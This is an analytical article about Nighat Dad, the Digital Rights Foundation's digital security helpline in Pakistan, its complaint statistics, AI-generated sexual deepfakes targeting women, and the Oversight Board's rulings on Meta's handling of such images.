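# Nighat Dad and the Digital Rights Foundation on deepfakes and online violence against women

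## Nighat Dad, the Digital Rights Foundation and its helpline

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer who works on privacy, free speech and violence against women online. She founded the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a women-led non-profit with an office in Lahore, and is its executive director. DRF dates its work from 2013. Its best-known service is a free helpline for people who face harassment, blackmail, fraud or hacking online. The helpline opened in December 2016 and had received 23,032 complaints by the end of 2025, according to DRF's *Annual Report Digital Security Helpline* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026). Dad and DRF base much of their case about deepfakes on what callers report, so their evidence depends on how the helpline handles and counts complaints.

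### Dad's career and roles

Dad earned her law degree at the University of the Punjab. Time magazine named her a Next Generation Leader in 2015, she won the Dutch government's Human Rights Tulip prize in 2016, and she became a TED fellow in 2017. These dates come from the World Movement for Democracy's short biography, *Nighat Dad (Pakistan)*, which also lists an advisory seat at Amnesty International from 2015 to 2017 and one at Microsoft from 2019, with no end date.

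Her most influential outside post is on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what may stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and recommends changes to Meta's rules. Meta funds the Board but does not control its rulings. Dad was among the first 20 members in May 2020, according to *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content* (2020) in Dawn, one of Pakistan's main English-language newspapers. The Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* still listed her in April 2026. She therefore deals with Meta both through her helpline, which asks the company to remove abusive posts, and through the Board, which judges how the company treats such posts. The Board rules as a body, so its decisions are not Dad's personal positions or DRF's.

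In October 2023 she joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory board on artificial intelligence, which took up the global governance of AI (Digital Rights Foundation, *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's High-level Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She has since left, according to HumanX's *THE AI STAGE TAKES EUROPE*, a page for an April 2026 conference, although some older biographies still list her as a current member. The same page includes her in a group of technology leaders who advise the French government on digital policy, but gives no start date.

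### What the terms mean

The broadest term DRF uses is technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV), which means abuse that targets people because of their gender and is carried out or amplified with digital tools. It includes stalking, blackmail and sharing someone's pictures without consent.

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Many deepfakes are not sexual. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude, near-nude or sexual images of a person, real or AI-generated, shared without that person's consent. *Digital Threats Against At-Risk Communities in Pakistan* (Baloch, 2026), another DRF publication, also counts threats to share such images as NCII.

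DRF also uses a wider category, image-based abuse, for any harmful use, creation or editing of a person's image without consent, even if the image shows no nudity. For example, someone may post an ordinary photograph of a woman with a suggestive caption, a few emojis or a certain song. Where her family's honour depends on her reputation, that can be enough to ruin her. Sarwar and colleagues argue that definitions limited to nudity miss much of the harm in South Asia. The helpline therefore records NCII and image-based abuse under separate labels.

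### Why the helpline opened

Before DRF launched its helpline, it ran training sessions on online safety under the name Hamara Internet, Urdu for "our internet". Participants, especially young girls, kept asking for help with abuse they were already facing. Sarwar and colleagues say these requests led to the helpline's launch. They also write that the murder that same year of Qandeel Baloch, who had become famous through her social media persona, drew the world's attention to the link between online harassment and offline violence, and to the need for a service combining legal help, emotional care and digital security.

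The service opened as the Cyber Harassment Helpline. DRF announced its present name, the Digital Security Helpline, in April 2025. By then it also served journalists, activists and civil society groups under digital attack. Because of this wider remit, the helpline's statistics can include cases that are not necessarily gender-based violence, such as a journalist losing a WhatsApp account to a fraudster.

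### How one complaint moves through the helpline

Sarwar and colleagues publish the account of a 41-year-old divorced woman from Lahore who had ended a relationship. About a month later, she found her picture and phone number online under captions calling her a "call girl". Her former partner had posted her photographs on TikTok, set to inappropriate songs, and strangers began to phone her. He threatened to ruin her reputation unless she married him. Nothing in her account suggests that the photographs were intimate.

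Her brother made the first contact because she was too afraid to speak. In 2025, relatives, friends and colleagues made 491 complaints, and the people affected made 2,514. Nine in ten complaints came by phone and nearly all the rest by email or social media chat, which suit people who live abroad or cannot talk privately at home. The lines are open from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., five days a week according to DRF's annual report and seven according to its newsletter *April 2026* (2026). Staff ask where the caller lives because that determines which investigators' office can take the case. They collect other personal details only when the case requires them.

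The caller next documents the abuse, which can be hard on WhatsApp because a "View Once" picture vanishes after a single viewing. If someone has broken into an account, the analyst guides the caller through recovering it, changing passwords and switching on two-factor authentication, an extra step at login. Baloch went through the 97 complaints between May 2024 and December 2025 that concerned digital security alone, and found that analysts had recommended the malware scanner Malwarebytes 75 times and other software only a handful of times. She explains that callers in a crisis need something that installs quickly on a cheap phone with a poor connection, and that recovery steps usually help them more than another app.

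The woman in Lahore had told her brother that she wanted to end her life. She recalls that she was hesitant at first and that the helpline's staff gave her space and time to explain. For most callers, emotional support seems to consist of a patient analyst on the phone. The helpline's breakdown of services for 2025 lists psychosocial counselling in only 19 of 3,012 complaints, while 1,277 callers received legal guidance with digital security support and 1,233 received legal guidance alone. The work is also hard on the staff. An analyst with about five years' experience told DRF that difficult cases affect her strongly and that she finds little time to recover between them.

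A caller who wants a post removed normally starts with the platform's own reporting form. If that fails or is unavailable, the helpline can escalate the complaint through a channel the platform keeps for trusted partners. Most complaints are never escalated. The helpline sent 221 escalations in 2025, including 133 to Meta's platforms. Analysts also explain how to file a case with the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), to which they refer most harassment complaints. The woman in Lahore filed a case, but her former partner went on posting from other accounts, and the harmful posts began to come down only after repeated follow-ups.

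Follow-up depends largely on the caller. Besides new complaints, the helpline logged 776 follow-ups in 2025, about a fifth of all contacts. Its confidentiality rules often prevent staff from calling people back without permission, because a call from a helpline can put a woman in danger at home. So DRF often cannot tell how a case ended, since a caller who stops making contact may have solved the problem or given up.

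### Volumes and types of complaint

The helpline's busiest recent year was 2021. Dawn reports 4,441 complaints that year and 11,681 over the helpline's first five years. The Digital Rights Foundation's press release *Over 20,000 cases of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence (TFGBV) received* (2025) reports 3,171 complaints in 2024 and a running total of 20,020. That leaves 5,168 for 2022 and 2023 together, or roughly 2,600 a year. In 2025 the helpline received 3,012.

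The people who made complaints in 2025 included 1,709 women, 1,279 men, 22 transgender women, one transgender man and one non-binary person. Men made up more than two-fifths of the total, a larger share than one might expect from the helpline's origins. The main categories in the annual report show that men and women call about different things.

| Complaint in 2025 | All | Women and transgender women | Men |
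|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | 672 | 203 | 469 |
| Hacking | 600 | 317 | 281 |
| Social engineering (tricking someone into giving up information or access) | 414 | 221 | 192 |
| Threats | 402 | 343 | 54 |
| Image-based abuse | 361 | 295 | 60 |
| Sextortion (blackmail with sexual material) | 293 | 260 | 33 |
| Other blackmail | 221 | 194 | 26 |
| NCII | 150 | 129 | 20 |

Hacking and social engineering affect men and women fairly evenly. Fraud mainly affects men, while women report about eight times as many cases of sextortion as men and more than six times as many cases of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Analysts applied a separate generative AI label to 32 complaints.

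The rows do not add up to the number of complaints, because one complaint can have several labels. If a man breaks into a woman's account, finds private pictures and threatens to publish them, her complaint may be labelled as hacking, sextortion and threats. The analysts applied about 4,550 labels to the 3,012 complaints across all categories. Fraud was involved in 672 complaints and hacking in 600, but the number involving at least one of them may be lower than 1,272 because some complaints may have both labels.

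### Reading the figures

Press coverage has tended to treat the helpline's annual total as a count of violence against women. Dawn reported in April 2025 that the helpline had received 3,171 complaints of technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV) the year before. The overstatement began with DRF, whose own press release described all 20,000 complaints since 2016 as TFGBV in its headline. The totals include fraud, and a man who loses his savings to a fake bank message has hardly suffered gendered violence. DRF's narrower category, "cyber harassment", also includes fraud. In 2025 it covered 2,586 complaints and left out 426, but 672 complaints involved fraud, so at least 246 of those must have been counted as cyber harassment. DRF has published no figure for TFGBV alone.

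A second error is the claim in ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* that complaints rose by almost half, from 2,029 in 2024 to 3,012 in 2025. Both numbers come from Baloch, whose study period begins in May 2024, so the first covers eight months and the second twelve. The full-year figure for 2024 was 3,171, so complaints fell by 5% in 2025. The monthly average was almost unchanged, at about 254 from May to December 2024 and 251 in 2025.

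Complaints may really have increased in 2026. The helpline received 370 in April 2026, and the Digital Rights Foundation's *April 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports 266 for April 2025. But a single month is weak evidence, and DRF released its annual report in the middle of that month, which may have prompted some people to call.

These numbers don't measure how common online abuse is in Pakistan. People reach the helpline only if they have heard of it, have a phone they can use in private and are willing to tell a stranger what happened. Three-quarters of callers first learned of it on social media, but Sarwar and colleagues cite a mobile industry survey in which only 58% of Pakistani women owned a mobile phone, against 93% of men, and 45% of women used mobile internet. Women with the least access, whose families may also watch them most closely, are probably the least likely to appear in the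 data.

The regional figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Punjab, where a little over half of Pakistanis live, accounted for 69.5% of complaints in 2025. Balochistan accounted for 3%, and the mountain region of Gilgit-Baltistan for only eight complaints. Sarwar and colleagues attribute the low numbers to poor access, limited awareness and social constraints. That is very plausible given the gaps in phone ownership, but the caseload cannot prove it, because the numbers would also be low if abuse were rarer there.

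The differences between women and men within the caseload are stronger evidence than the totals because they do not depend on how many people know about the helpline. They still have some bias. For instance, shame may keep men from reporting sextortion, so the real gap could be narrower than eight to one, though closing it would take a great deal of underreporting by men.

The evidence on whether callers are satisfied is weaker. DRF reports a 100% satisfaction rate from a survey of 39 respondents, of whom 37 said the help had reduced their risk and two did not answer. DRF also writes that all 39 felt supported, but among those who had spoken to staff by phone, two said they did not feel emotionally supported and one said maybe. The respondents were also unusual. Sixteen were journalists or activists, who made up about 4% of the year's complainants, and 23 had used email or social media, which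 brought in about a tenth of complaints. The survey shows that some well-connected clients were grateful for the help, but it provides little evidence about the typical caller, who phones once from Punjab and may not contact the helpline again.

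## How AI-generated sexual imagery changed the harm and the helpline's work

The helpline was handling faked pictures before generative AI came into common use. *Cyber Harassment Helpline Report 2023* (Basit, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 complaints about edited images, 33 of them from women. It also describes loan apps that copied borrowers' contacts and photo galleries. In some cases the lenders blackmailed borrowers with edited intimate pictures. The helpline had no separate label for AI that year, so nobody can tell how many of the 35 complaints involved it.

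In her foreword to that report, Dad called generative AI an alarming trend because it makes authentic content harder to recognise, and warned of serious real-world consequences, particularly for women. The report covers 2023 but came out in April 2024, two months after a general election in which people spread deepfakes of women politicians and journalists. The election probably prompted her warning more than the 2023 complaints did. Dawn still put AI in its headline, *Report notes use of AI for violence against women* (2024).

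The Digital Rights Foundation writes in its comment to the Oversight Board, *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026), that its helpline began to receive cases of AI-generated image abuse only after the election. On this account, attackers used the technique first on prominent women and later on private individuals. That is plausible, but analysts may have classified earlier AI fakes as edited images.

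In *Undress, Redress, Oppress*, an essay in DRF's magazine, Syeda Aliza Sajjad (2025) explains that the technique could spread so easily because harassers no longer need to work in Photoshop, which often gave clumsy results. Anyone with a smartphone can now make a convincing fake from an ordinary photograph. (Syeda Aliza Sajjad is not the Anmol Sajjad who co-writes the helpline's reports.)

Attacks on women in public life continued after the election. In 2024 someone circulated a sexual deepfake of Azma Bukhari, the information minister of Punjab. On 16 November 2025 Benazir Shah, the editor of Geo Fact Check, posted on X that a video of her was AI-generated. She asked Pakistan's information minister to act, and he responded positively. The video was still on X two weeks later, when Sajjad's essay appeared, even though Shah had called it out and users had reported it.

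### Why exposing a fake may not end the harm

DRF argues that deepfakes often cause harm even when people know they are fake, so exposing them is not always a remedy. Its comment to the Board describes a call to the helpline about deepfakes that showed Pakistani actors kissing. According to the caller, one actor's brother said that the family knew the pictures were fake, but that he would kill her if anyone else saw them.

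The threat makes sense only if honour depends on what outsiders see and might say, whatever the woman did. Her family knows the picture is fake but cannot explain that to every neighbour, and they fear losing more standing with each new viewer. She would be safer if fewer people saw the picture. Labelling it as AI-generated would not protect her from her brother, who already knows it is fake.

Digital Rights Foundation gives this secondhand account in a footnote and doesn't say what happened next. It is good evidence that some families reason this way, but it doesn't show how many do.

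A case involving real pictures supports the same argument. Sarwar and colleagues publish the account of a married woman who met a man through a Facebook group and sent him personal pictures. He demanded 30,000 rupees and later 100,000. When she could not pay, he posted the pictures again from an account in her name. Her family and neighbours accused her of uploading them herself, and her sisters-in-law suggested that her husband divorce her. People who blame a woman without finding out who posted her pictures are also unlikely to find out whether the pictures were made with AI.

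The same reaction makes fakes useful to blackmailers. In 2023, 48% of women's complaints about misused images also involved blackmail, according to Basit and colleagues. Blackmailers used to need a compromising picture or the skill to fabricate one, but with AI a profile photograph is enough. A woman can therefore no longer protect herself by never sharing an intimate picture. The only sure protection is to post no photographs at all, and many women already felt that pressure. Basit and colleagues cite an earlier DRF study in which 70% of respondents feared that someone would misuse pictures they posted online.

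Exposing a video as fake still has some value. Shah could reach a large audience, and a public denial may protect a journalist's credibility even while the video stays up. A private woman has no such audience, and her denial may alert people who had not seen the picture.

DRF also argues that the danger is not confined to Pakistan. In its comment, DRF mentions multiple helpline cases involving honour killings of Pakistani women who had been living in Italy or the UK. Some were killed there, and others after they were forced to travel to Pakistan. The passage concerns AI-generated intimate imagery, but DRF does not say that images of any kind led to these deaths. The cases support the narrower claim that a woman may face honour violence wherever she lives.

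Dad's emphasis has moved from deception towards control. In her 2024 foreword, she worried about telling real content from fake. In the Digital Rights Foundation's May 2026 press release, *Inside Pakistan's Digital Abuse Crisis*, she described deepfakes, hacking, sexual blackmail and organised harassment as "tools of control" that people use on women and marginalised groups. She also said digital violence was reshaping people's safety, careers and ability to take part in public life. The brother's threat fits this later view better, because the fake endangered the actor even though it did not deceive her family.

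### Images without nudity

The pictures behind that threat showed a kiss. DRF cites such cases to argue that a clothed or suggestive image can be as dangerous as an explicit one.

Some of the helpline's examples contain nothing sexual, so a rule based on nudity would miss them. One staff member told Basit and colleagues that people often post pictures of transgender callers from before and after their transition, and that these pictures attract harassment. Sajjad describes coordinated campaigns that leaked transgender people's pre-transition photographs and identity cards.

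It would also miss a newer use of AI. Sajjad describes men on X who take women's photographs and use AI either to undress the women or to cover them in more "modest" clothing. She considers both sexual harassment, since in each case a stranger alters a woman's body to suit himself. Both acts are wrong because the woman did not consent, but nudification probably carries a greater risk of physical danger because it threatens her reputation. A woman may feel humiliated when a stranger covers her up, but her family is unlikely to think the picture disgraces them.

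The evidence only partly supports DRF's comparison. In 2025 the helpline recorded more than twice as many complaints of image-based abuse as of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). This suggests that misuse of non-intimate images is common, but complaint counts are weak evidence of severity, and Sarwar and colleagues do not break down outcomes by type of image. Individual cases are more informative. The divorced woman in Lahore told her brother that she wanted to end her life after her former partner posted photographs that do not appear to have been intimate. An ordinary picture can therefore do extreme harm, though nobody has shown that it does so as often as an explicit one.

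Chayn, a non-profit that supports survivors of gender-based violence, has also studied the harms of non-explicit images. The study is not an independent check on DRF's view, because DRF was one of Chayn's two partner organisations in Pakistan and Chayn says the partners' knowledge guided the research. Chayn also thanks Dad and two of her colleagues by name.

### What the case counts show

The helpline's labels for images changed between 2023 and 2025. The earlier figures below come from Basit and colleagues and the later ones from Sarwar and colleagues.

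| Label | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NCII | 178 | 150 |
| Non-consensual use of images or information | 334 | No separate label |
| Edited images | 35 | No separate label |
| Image-based abuse, including edited images | No such label | 361 |
| Generative AI or deepfake | No such label | 32 |
| All complaints | 2,473 | 3,012 |

The 32 AI cases made up about 1% of complaints in 2025. Thirty concerned women or transgender women and two concerned men. The share of women (94%) was higher than for sextortion (89%) or NCII (86%), though a few more male callers would have closed the gap.

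Sarwar and colleagues write that the helpline had more AI cases in 2024, but they do not say how many. The Digital Rights Foundation's press release on the 2024 caseload mentions AI-generated images during the election but also gives no count. The size of the fall is therefore unknown, and the fall may be due to chance, since a count of about 32 can easily vary by six or so. A drop from 40, for example, would be weak evidence of a real change.

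Sarwar and colleagues caution against concluding that the abuse is diminishing. They accept that cases targeting private individuals may have declined, but point to DRF research that suggests growing use of AI imagery in online reactions to incidents. Their concession is significant because private individuals make up most of the helpline's callers. The research may show that AI abuse is growing elsewhere, but it gives no reason to doubt the helpline's own count.

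The labels are a better reason for doubt, because image-based abuse includes edited pictures and analysts may have filed some AI fakes there. A woman usually knows that a picture of her is fake, but she may not know how someone made it. If a blackmailer only threatens to publish a picture, she may never see it. The true number of AI cases is therefore probably higher than 32. But this problem also existed in 2024, so it can explain a fall only if analysts missed more AI cases in 2025 than in 2024.

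Analysts may have changed how they applied the label, because their use of other labels clearly shifted. Baloch counts 282 sextortion entries for women and transgender women from May 2024 to December 2025. Sarwar and colleagues count 260 in 2025 alone, which leaves only 22 for the last eight months of 2024. Entries for other blackmail fell from 306 in those eight months to 194 in all of 2025. The two categories together stayed fairly steady, averaging about 41 entries a month in the 2024 period and 38 in 2025. Analysts had almost certainly begun to record as sextortion what they used to call blackmail. A similar change could easily affect a label with only 32 entries.

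The helpline's data also has a gap in attacks on public figures. Only 47 women journalists and four women in government contacted it in 2025, and a minister or a well-known editor has other places to turn. Complaints from journalists and media practitioners fell from 121 in 2024 to 94 in 2025, although Sarwar and colleagues describe a significant increase in complaints from journalists facing threats and censorship. The election deepfakes had targeted journalists and politicians, so the lack of a general election in 2025 may explain part of the fall in AI cases.

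Sarwar and colleagues cite a 2025 UN Women survey of women in public life, in which nearly one in four reported AI-assisted abuse, including deepfakes and altered voices. That is far higher than the helpline's 1%, but the two figures are compatible. UN Women asked women what they had experienced, while the helpline counts everyone who contacts it, including hundreds of men who have lost money to fraud.

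Even so, the records contain no sign of a large rise in image abuse hidden under another label. The two 2023 labels for misused and edited images cover at most 369 complaints, because some complaints may have had both. In 2025, the helpline recorded 361 complaints of image-based abuse, even though it received about a fifth more complaints overall than in 2023. The comparison is rough because the definitions changed, but a surge in AI fakes among callers should have raised the 2025 figure.

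DRF claims more in its publicity than these numbers support. Its May 2026 press release on Baloch's study lists deepfake abuse among the major emerging threats. Baloch counts 514 entries for women and transgender women in a category that combines deepfakes with other misused or edited images but excludes NCII, which she counts separately. In 2025, when the helpline recorded image-based abuse and generative AI separately, it had 295 entries for women and transgender women in the first category and 30 in the second. Recognised deepfakes were therefore probably a small part of the 514.

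Sajjad attributes to "global research" the claim that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 99% of those target women and girls. The figures are a company's estimate from 2023. They leave out still pictures and don't show how many women have been targeted. An outside company also can't count what people send each other on WhatsApp, which accounts for 34% of the helpline's cases. The helpline's figure of 30 out of 32 also suggests that women are the main targets, but the exact global percentages are a poor guide to Pakistan in 2026.

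### AI videos after a child's murder

Some of the abuse DRF now studies is unlikely ever to lead to a complaint. In June 2026 a seven-year-old girl was raped and murdered in Sargodha, a city in Punjab. For the foundation's *Violation Even After Death*, DRF researchers Maria Nazar and Sara Imran analysed more than 60 posts and comments reacting to the crime on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

They found more than 20 TikTok accounts devoted to the case, which posted at least four or five AI-generated videos every day. The videos used the likenesses of the girl and a suspect, sensationalised the crime and promoted sympathy for him. Some accounts were new, while others had previously posted different AI content. Nazar and Imran believe that people exploit such crimes for sexual gratification or money. Switching to a widely discussed crime is consistent with a financial motive because it attracts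 viewers, but the switch alone doesn't prove one.

DRF describes similar reactions to earlier events. After 17-year-old online personality Sana Yousaf was murdered in 2025, people made deepfakes in which she appeared to absolve the suspect. Later that year, users posted sexualised content about a woman killed alongside her husband in the name of honour. During the floods of September 2025, DRF found hyper-sexualised AI images of women as distressed flood victims. These images may not depict any real person, in which case nobody could complain that her likeness had been used.

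These studies support DRF's point that the helpline misses part of the problem, but they are weaker evidence that the problem is growing. DRF's researchers looked at events that had already provoked an ugly reaction online, and a sample of 60 posts and comments about one crime cannot establish a trend. Growth is still likely because the tools have become cheaper and easier to use, but to measure it, researchers would need to sample posts in the same way over several years.

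### Changes to the helpline's work

DRF has responded partly by creating an Emerging Threats Lab to address more sophisticated digital attacks in South Asia. It announced the lab in April 2025, together with the helpline's new name. In the 2025 annual report, Dad said the lab was still developing steadily and aimed to understand how digital risks evolve. Sarwar and colleagues report no findings from the lab, so its effect on callers is unclear.

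The helpline now lists AI-generated and manipulated images, video and audio among the threats its analysts advise on. Much of the work is the same as for real pictures, since a caller still has to save evidence, report the post and perhaps file a legal complaint. But if a fake is taken down, the attacker can quickly make another from the same photograph.

Analysts already knew that repeated abuse could be exhausting. One woman journalist told DRF that fake accounts first used her name and photographs in 2021. Her pictures resurfaced in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and DRF helped her report them and get them taken down. She said each removal brought only temporary relief, and she now avoids searching for her image because she fears what she may find. She didn't mention AI, but AI makes it easier for this kind of abuse to recur.

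In the 2025 annual report, Dad suggests that the helpline explore using AI tools to detect threats early and assist survivors. She had earlier said in DRF's April 2025 press release that cultural nuance, emotional intelligence and lived experience "cannot be programmed", and warned against cutting costs at the expense of safety. The two positions are consistent if the tools support analysts and do not replace them. Software that finds copies of an image would probably help someone like the threatened actor more than software that detects fakes, because her brother already knew that the pictures were fake.

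## What Dad and DRF ask of platforms

The helpline made 221 escalations in 2025, including 133 to Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Most of the 221 concerned image-based abuse, bullying, fake profiles, defamation or lost accounts. DRF gives no separate figures for deepfakes, so the results only show how platforms treat its complaints in general.

### How platforms answered the helpline

Sarwar and colleagues report average response times of 1.5 days at WhatsApp, 1.6 at TikTok, 5.4 at Facebook and 6.1 at Instagram. The median at both Facebook and Instagram was three days, longer than the 48 hours some laws now allow for removing intimate images.

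DRF publishes the median time complaints take because platforms usually measure their service to trusted partners that way, and this lets the figures be compared. It also publishes the average because some cases took 28 to 90 days or longer, which the median doesn't reflect. If nine complaints take three days each and a tenth takes 90, the median is three days, but the average is almost 12. The average isn't enough alone either, since a few very slow cases can make the usual service look worse than it is.

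YouTube responded to DRF's escalations in 2.4 days on average, less than half as long as Facebook took, but rejected a high proportion of them. It typically sent a standard reply that the content broke no rules, even after DRF had explained the context and pointed to violations of local law. DRF believes YouTube misapplied its own policies. DRF doesn't describe the rejected videos, so outsiders can't judge how often it was right.

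In the same report, which Dad helped edit, DRF asks platforms to treat trusted partners' reports as urgent, keep the channels for these reports open during internal reorganisations, and publish figures for each country on how they handle them. These changes would mainly help people who reach an organisation like DRF, and Sarwar and colleagues accept that protecting survivors should not depend on civil society alone. DRF has therefore also pressed Meta to change its general rules, partly through the Oversight Board.

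### Dad's two roles

DRF sent the Board public comments on two sets of cases about sexual deepfakes, in 2024 and 2026. Dad runs DRF and sits on the Board. Neither the comments nor the Board's rulings, which cite DRF, mention that she does both.

A panel of five members decides each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the result. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* explains that, under the original bylaws, four panellists were picked at random and the fifth came from the region concerned. An Indian case could well have gone to a panel with a Pakistani member. The current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) include a code of conduct covering conflicts of interest, recusals and disqualifications. But the two rulings don't name the panellists or say whether anyone stood aside, so it isn't clear from them whether Dad took part. They also state that decisions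 do not necessarily represent every member's views.

Her position makes the rulings somewhat weaker as independent support for DRF. But her position probably doesn't explain the rulings, because other organisations asked for similar things. The human rights group WITNESS describes its 2026 submission in *Consent at the Centre*. That submission also called for a presumption of non-consent, human review and a dedicated way to report such images.

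### The Indian and American pictures

The 2024 cases concerned two AI-generated nudes. One resembled an Indian public figure and came from an Instagram account that posted only AI-made or manipulated pictures of Indian women. A user reported it, but Meta's system closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and then automatically closed the user's appeal too. Meta removed the picture only after the Board chose the case. The other picture, on Facebook, showed someone groping a woman who resembled an American public figure. Meta's software removed it automatically because reviewers had already added an identical image to a bank of banned pictures.

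Afzaal and Tariq (2024), in *Digital Rights Foundation Public Comment on Oversight Board Cases*, suspected that the women's ethnicity and identity explained the difference. Meta told the Board that it had banked the American picture because of press reports, and that it had found none about the Indian one. Two cases can't establish a general bias. Still, if Meta waits for press coverage, it will tend to protect the women journalists write about, which could produce much of the inequality DRF objected to.

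Afzaal and Tariq asked Meta for a public section of its rules on deepfakes, better automatic detection and labels on AI-generated content. They also wanted Meta to work with AI developers on watermarks, which would help software recognise such content. They thought public figures and private individuals should get similar protection, even when the poster has not tagged them. They described one way people evade the rules that software examining only the picture would miss. Users had posted deepfakes of two Pakistani public figures with stickers over the nudity, while others offered links to the uncovered versions in the comments.

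The Oversight Board's ruling, *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), found that both pictures had to be removed. The Board agreed with DRF that Meta's rules were unclear. Meta banned such pictures as "derogatory sexualized photoshop" under its bullying policy, but the RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims, told the Board it had never heard of that rule. The Board wanted Meta to move the rule into its policy on sexual exploitation, replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and find a broader word than "photoshop".

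The Board disagreed with DRF about labels. Afzaal and Tariq had wanted labels to prevent confusion and misinformation, but the Board reasoned that sharing and viewing these pictures does harm even if nobody is fooled, so only removal would protect the women. This reasoning fits DRF's later account of the actor whose brother threatened her over a picture he knew to be fake.

The Board also recommended that Meta treat signs that a sexual image is AI-generated as evidence of non-consent. It rejected a broader presumption that would have covered real intimate images as well, because it concluded that Meta would have removed too much legitimate content and that Meta's automated tools could not have applied the rule.

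### Grok and the 2026 video

By the time DRF submitted its second comment, in February 2026, anyone on X could ask Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, to make such pictures. Users had been telling it to undress women in existing photographs or show them in lingerie, swimsuits or torn clothing. DRF writes that people misused pictures of hundreds of thousands of women this way, but it gives no source for the number. The Board does not oversee X, but it had just taken up a similar problem at Meta.

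In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day as potentially harmful, and two users then reported it, but no human reviewed it in response. One of the two users told the Board that the video was an AI-generated impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account. After the Board asked about the video, Meta's experts decided that it broke no rules but restricted it to adults.

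Meta said it had no sign that the woman was real, because she had not reported the video herself. If she had, Meta would have removed it as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but she had already left the platform. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argued that Meta had wrongly applied a nudity rule to a complaint about impersonation.

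DRF made a similar argument and no longer asked for labels. It cited the Board's 2024 ruling to argue that only removal works. It also rejected age limits, because a video restricted to adults can still ruin a woman's reputation and spread to other platforms. Adults are also the people most likely to punish a woman for what they have seen. Stricter age checks would not solve this and could threaten users' privacy.

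In the second ruling, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (23 June 2026), the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the post. The Board called AI-generated impersonation "non-consensual by default" and quoted DRF's warning that an age limit can amount to dismissing the complaint. It used DRF's remark about honour killings of Pakistani women in Italy and the UK less carefully. In a sentence about AI-generated images, it presented the women as targets of abuse who were later killed, a link DRF had not made.

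The table compares DRF's main requests with the ruling and with Meta's reply, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), last updated on 22 September.

| DRF's request | Board | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Remove such images instead of restricting them to adults | Agreed | Promised to remove this video, but prefers age limits for some AI imagery |
| Presume non-consent for private individuals | Agreed in part, for any real person | Called the Board's version unworkable |
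| Create a separate reporting category | Agreed | Still assessing it |
| Ensure rapid human review and stop closing reports automatically | Criticised delays but made no specific recommendation | No reply on this point |
| Match and block re-uploads | No recommendation | Pointed to existing matching services |
| Give trusted partners priority | No recommendation | Already accepts their reports as evidence of non-consent |

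The Board doubted that trusted partners could do much for most victims, because so many such images now circulate. DRF's 133 escalations to Meta in a year support that doubt. The Board preferred to let users name "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that could report intimate images on their behalf.

### What Meta has changed

Meta must obey the Board's decision on a particular post, but it only has to respond to recommendations. It lists all three new recommendations as "assessing feasibility". That label is misleading for the proposed presumption, because Meta calls it operationally unfeasible in the same reply, which is close to a refusal.

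The 2024 recommendations have fared little better. CBS News' *Meta failing to curb spread of many sexualized AI deepfake celebrity images* reported in 2025 that Meta had ruled out adding "non-consensual" to the photoshop rule for the time being and was unlikely to move the rule. That October, Meta extended its rule against NCII to AI-generated images, which was a real improvement, but it still doesn't treat AI generation as evidence of non-consent. Meta says it has implemented the recommendation to combine its rules, while the Oversight Board considers that recommendation "reframed".

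Meta's reporting tools are an example of the unequal treatment DRF complains about. The company has a special form for reporting deepfake intimate imagery, but at the time of the June ruling only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Even so, famous American women don't always get good protection. CBS News found dozens of sexualised fakes of two American actors still on Facebook after it had alerted Meta, and an account with 2.8 million followers had shared one of the fakes.

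### What a presumption would cover

DRF and the Board mean different things by presuming non-consent. DRF would apply the presumption to private individuals whenever there are credible signs of impersonation or AI manipulation. The Board's version also covers public figures, but reviewers must first find signs that the image impersonates a real person, for example in the caption or comments. If they find none and the poster has disclosed the use of AI, they may conclude that the woman in the image does not exist.

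This leaves a serious gap, because a man who wants to shame his former girlfriend could label a video of her as AI-generated and leave out her name. Reviewers might think the woman was invented, even though her neighbours would recognise her at once. She would then depend on someone who knows her to report the video.

DRF's version of the presumption has a different weakness because it covers only private individuals. They do need more help, since they can't count on press coverage to alert Meta. But the presumption would not protect the actor whose brother threatened to kill her, because she is a public figure. She would have to rely on DRF's separate request for a ban on sexualised AI depictions of any real person without their full consent. WITNESS avoids the problem by extending the presumption to every identifiable person in a realistic sexual fake.

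### Objections to the proposals

Meta objects that people sometimes share such images willingly. If a woman posts an AI-generated picture of herself in underwear, for example, Meta would rather restrict it to adults than delete it. The Oversight Board has criticised Meta before for removing legitimate nudity, including pictures about breast cancer, and accepts that presuming such images are unwanted would cause some mistakes. But the Board pointed out in 2024 that Meta already presumes this about the images it bans as sexualised photoshop, so Meta has accepted the principle.

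Wrongly leaving up a fake is also harder to undo than wrongly removing a picture, because Meta can restore the picture but can't make a woman's neighbours forget the fake. That is a good reason to accept some wrongful removals, though neither Meta nor the Board estimates how many there would be. DRF also doesn't explain how a woman would show that she had consented to her own picture.

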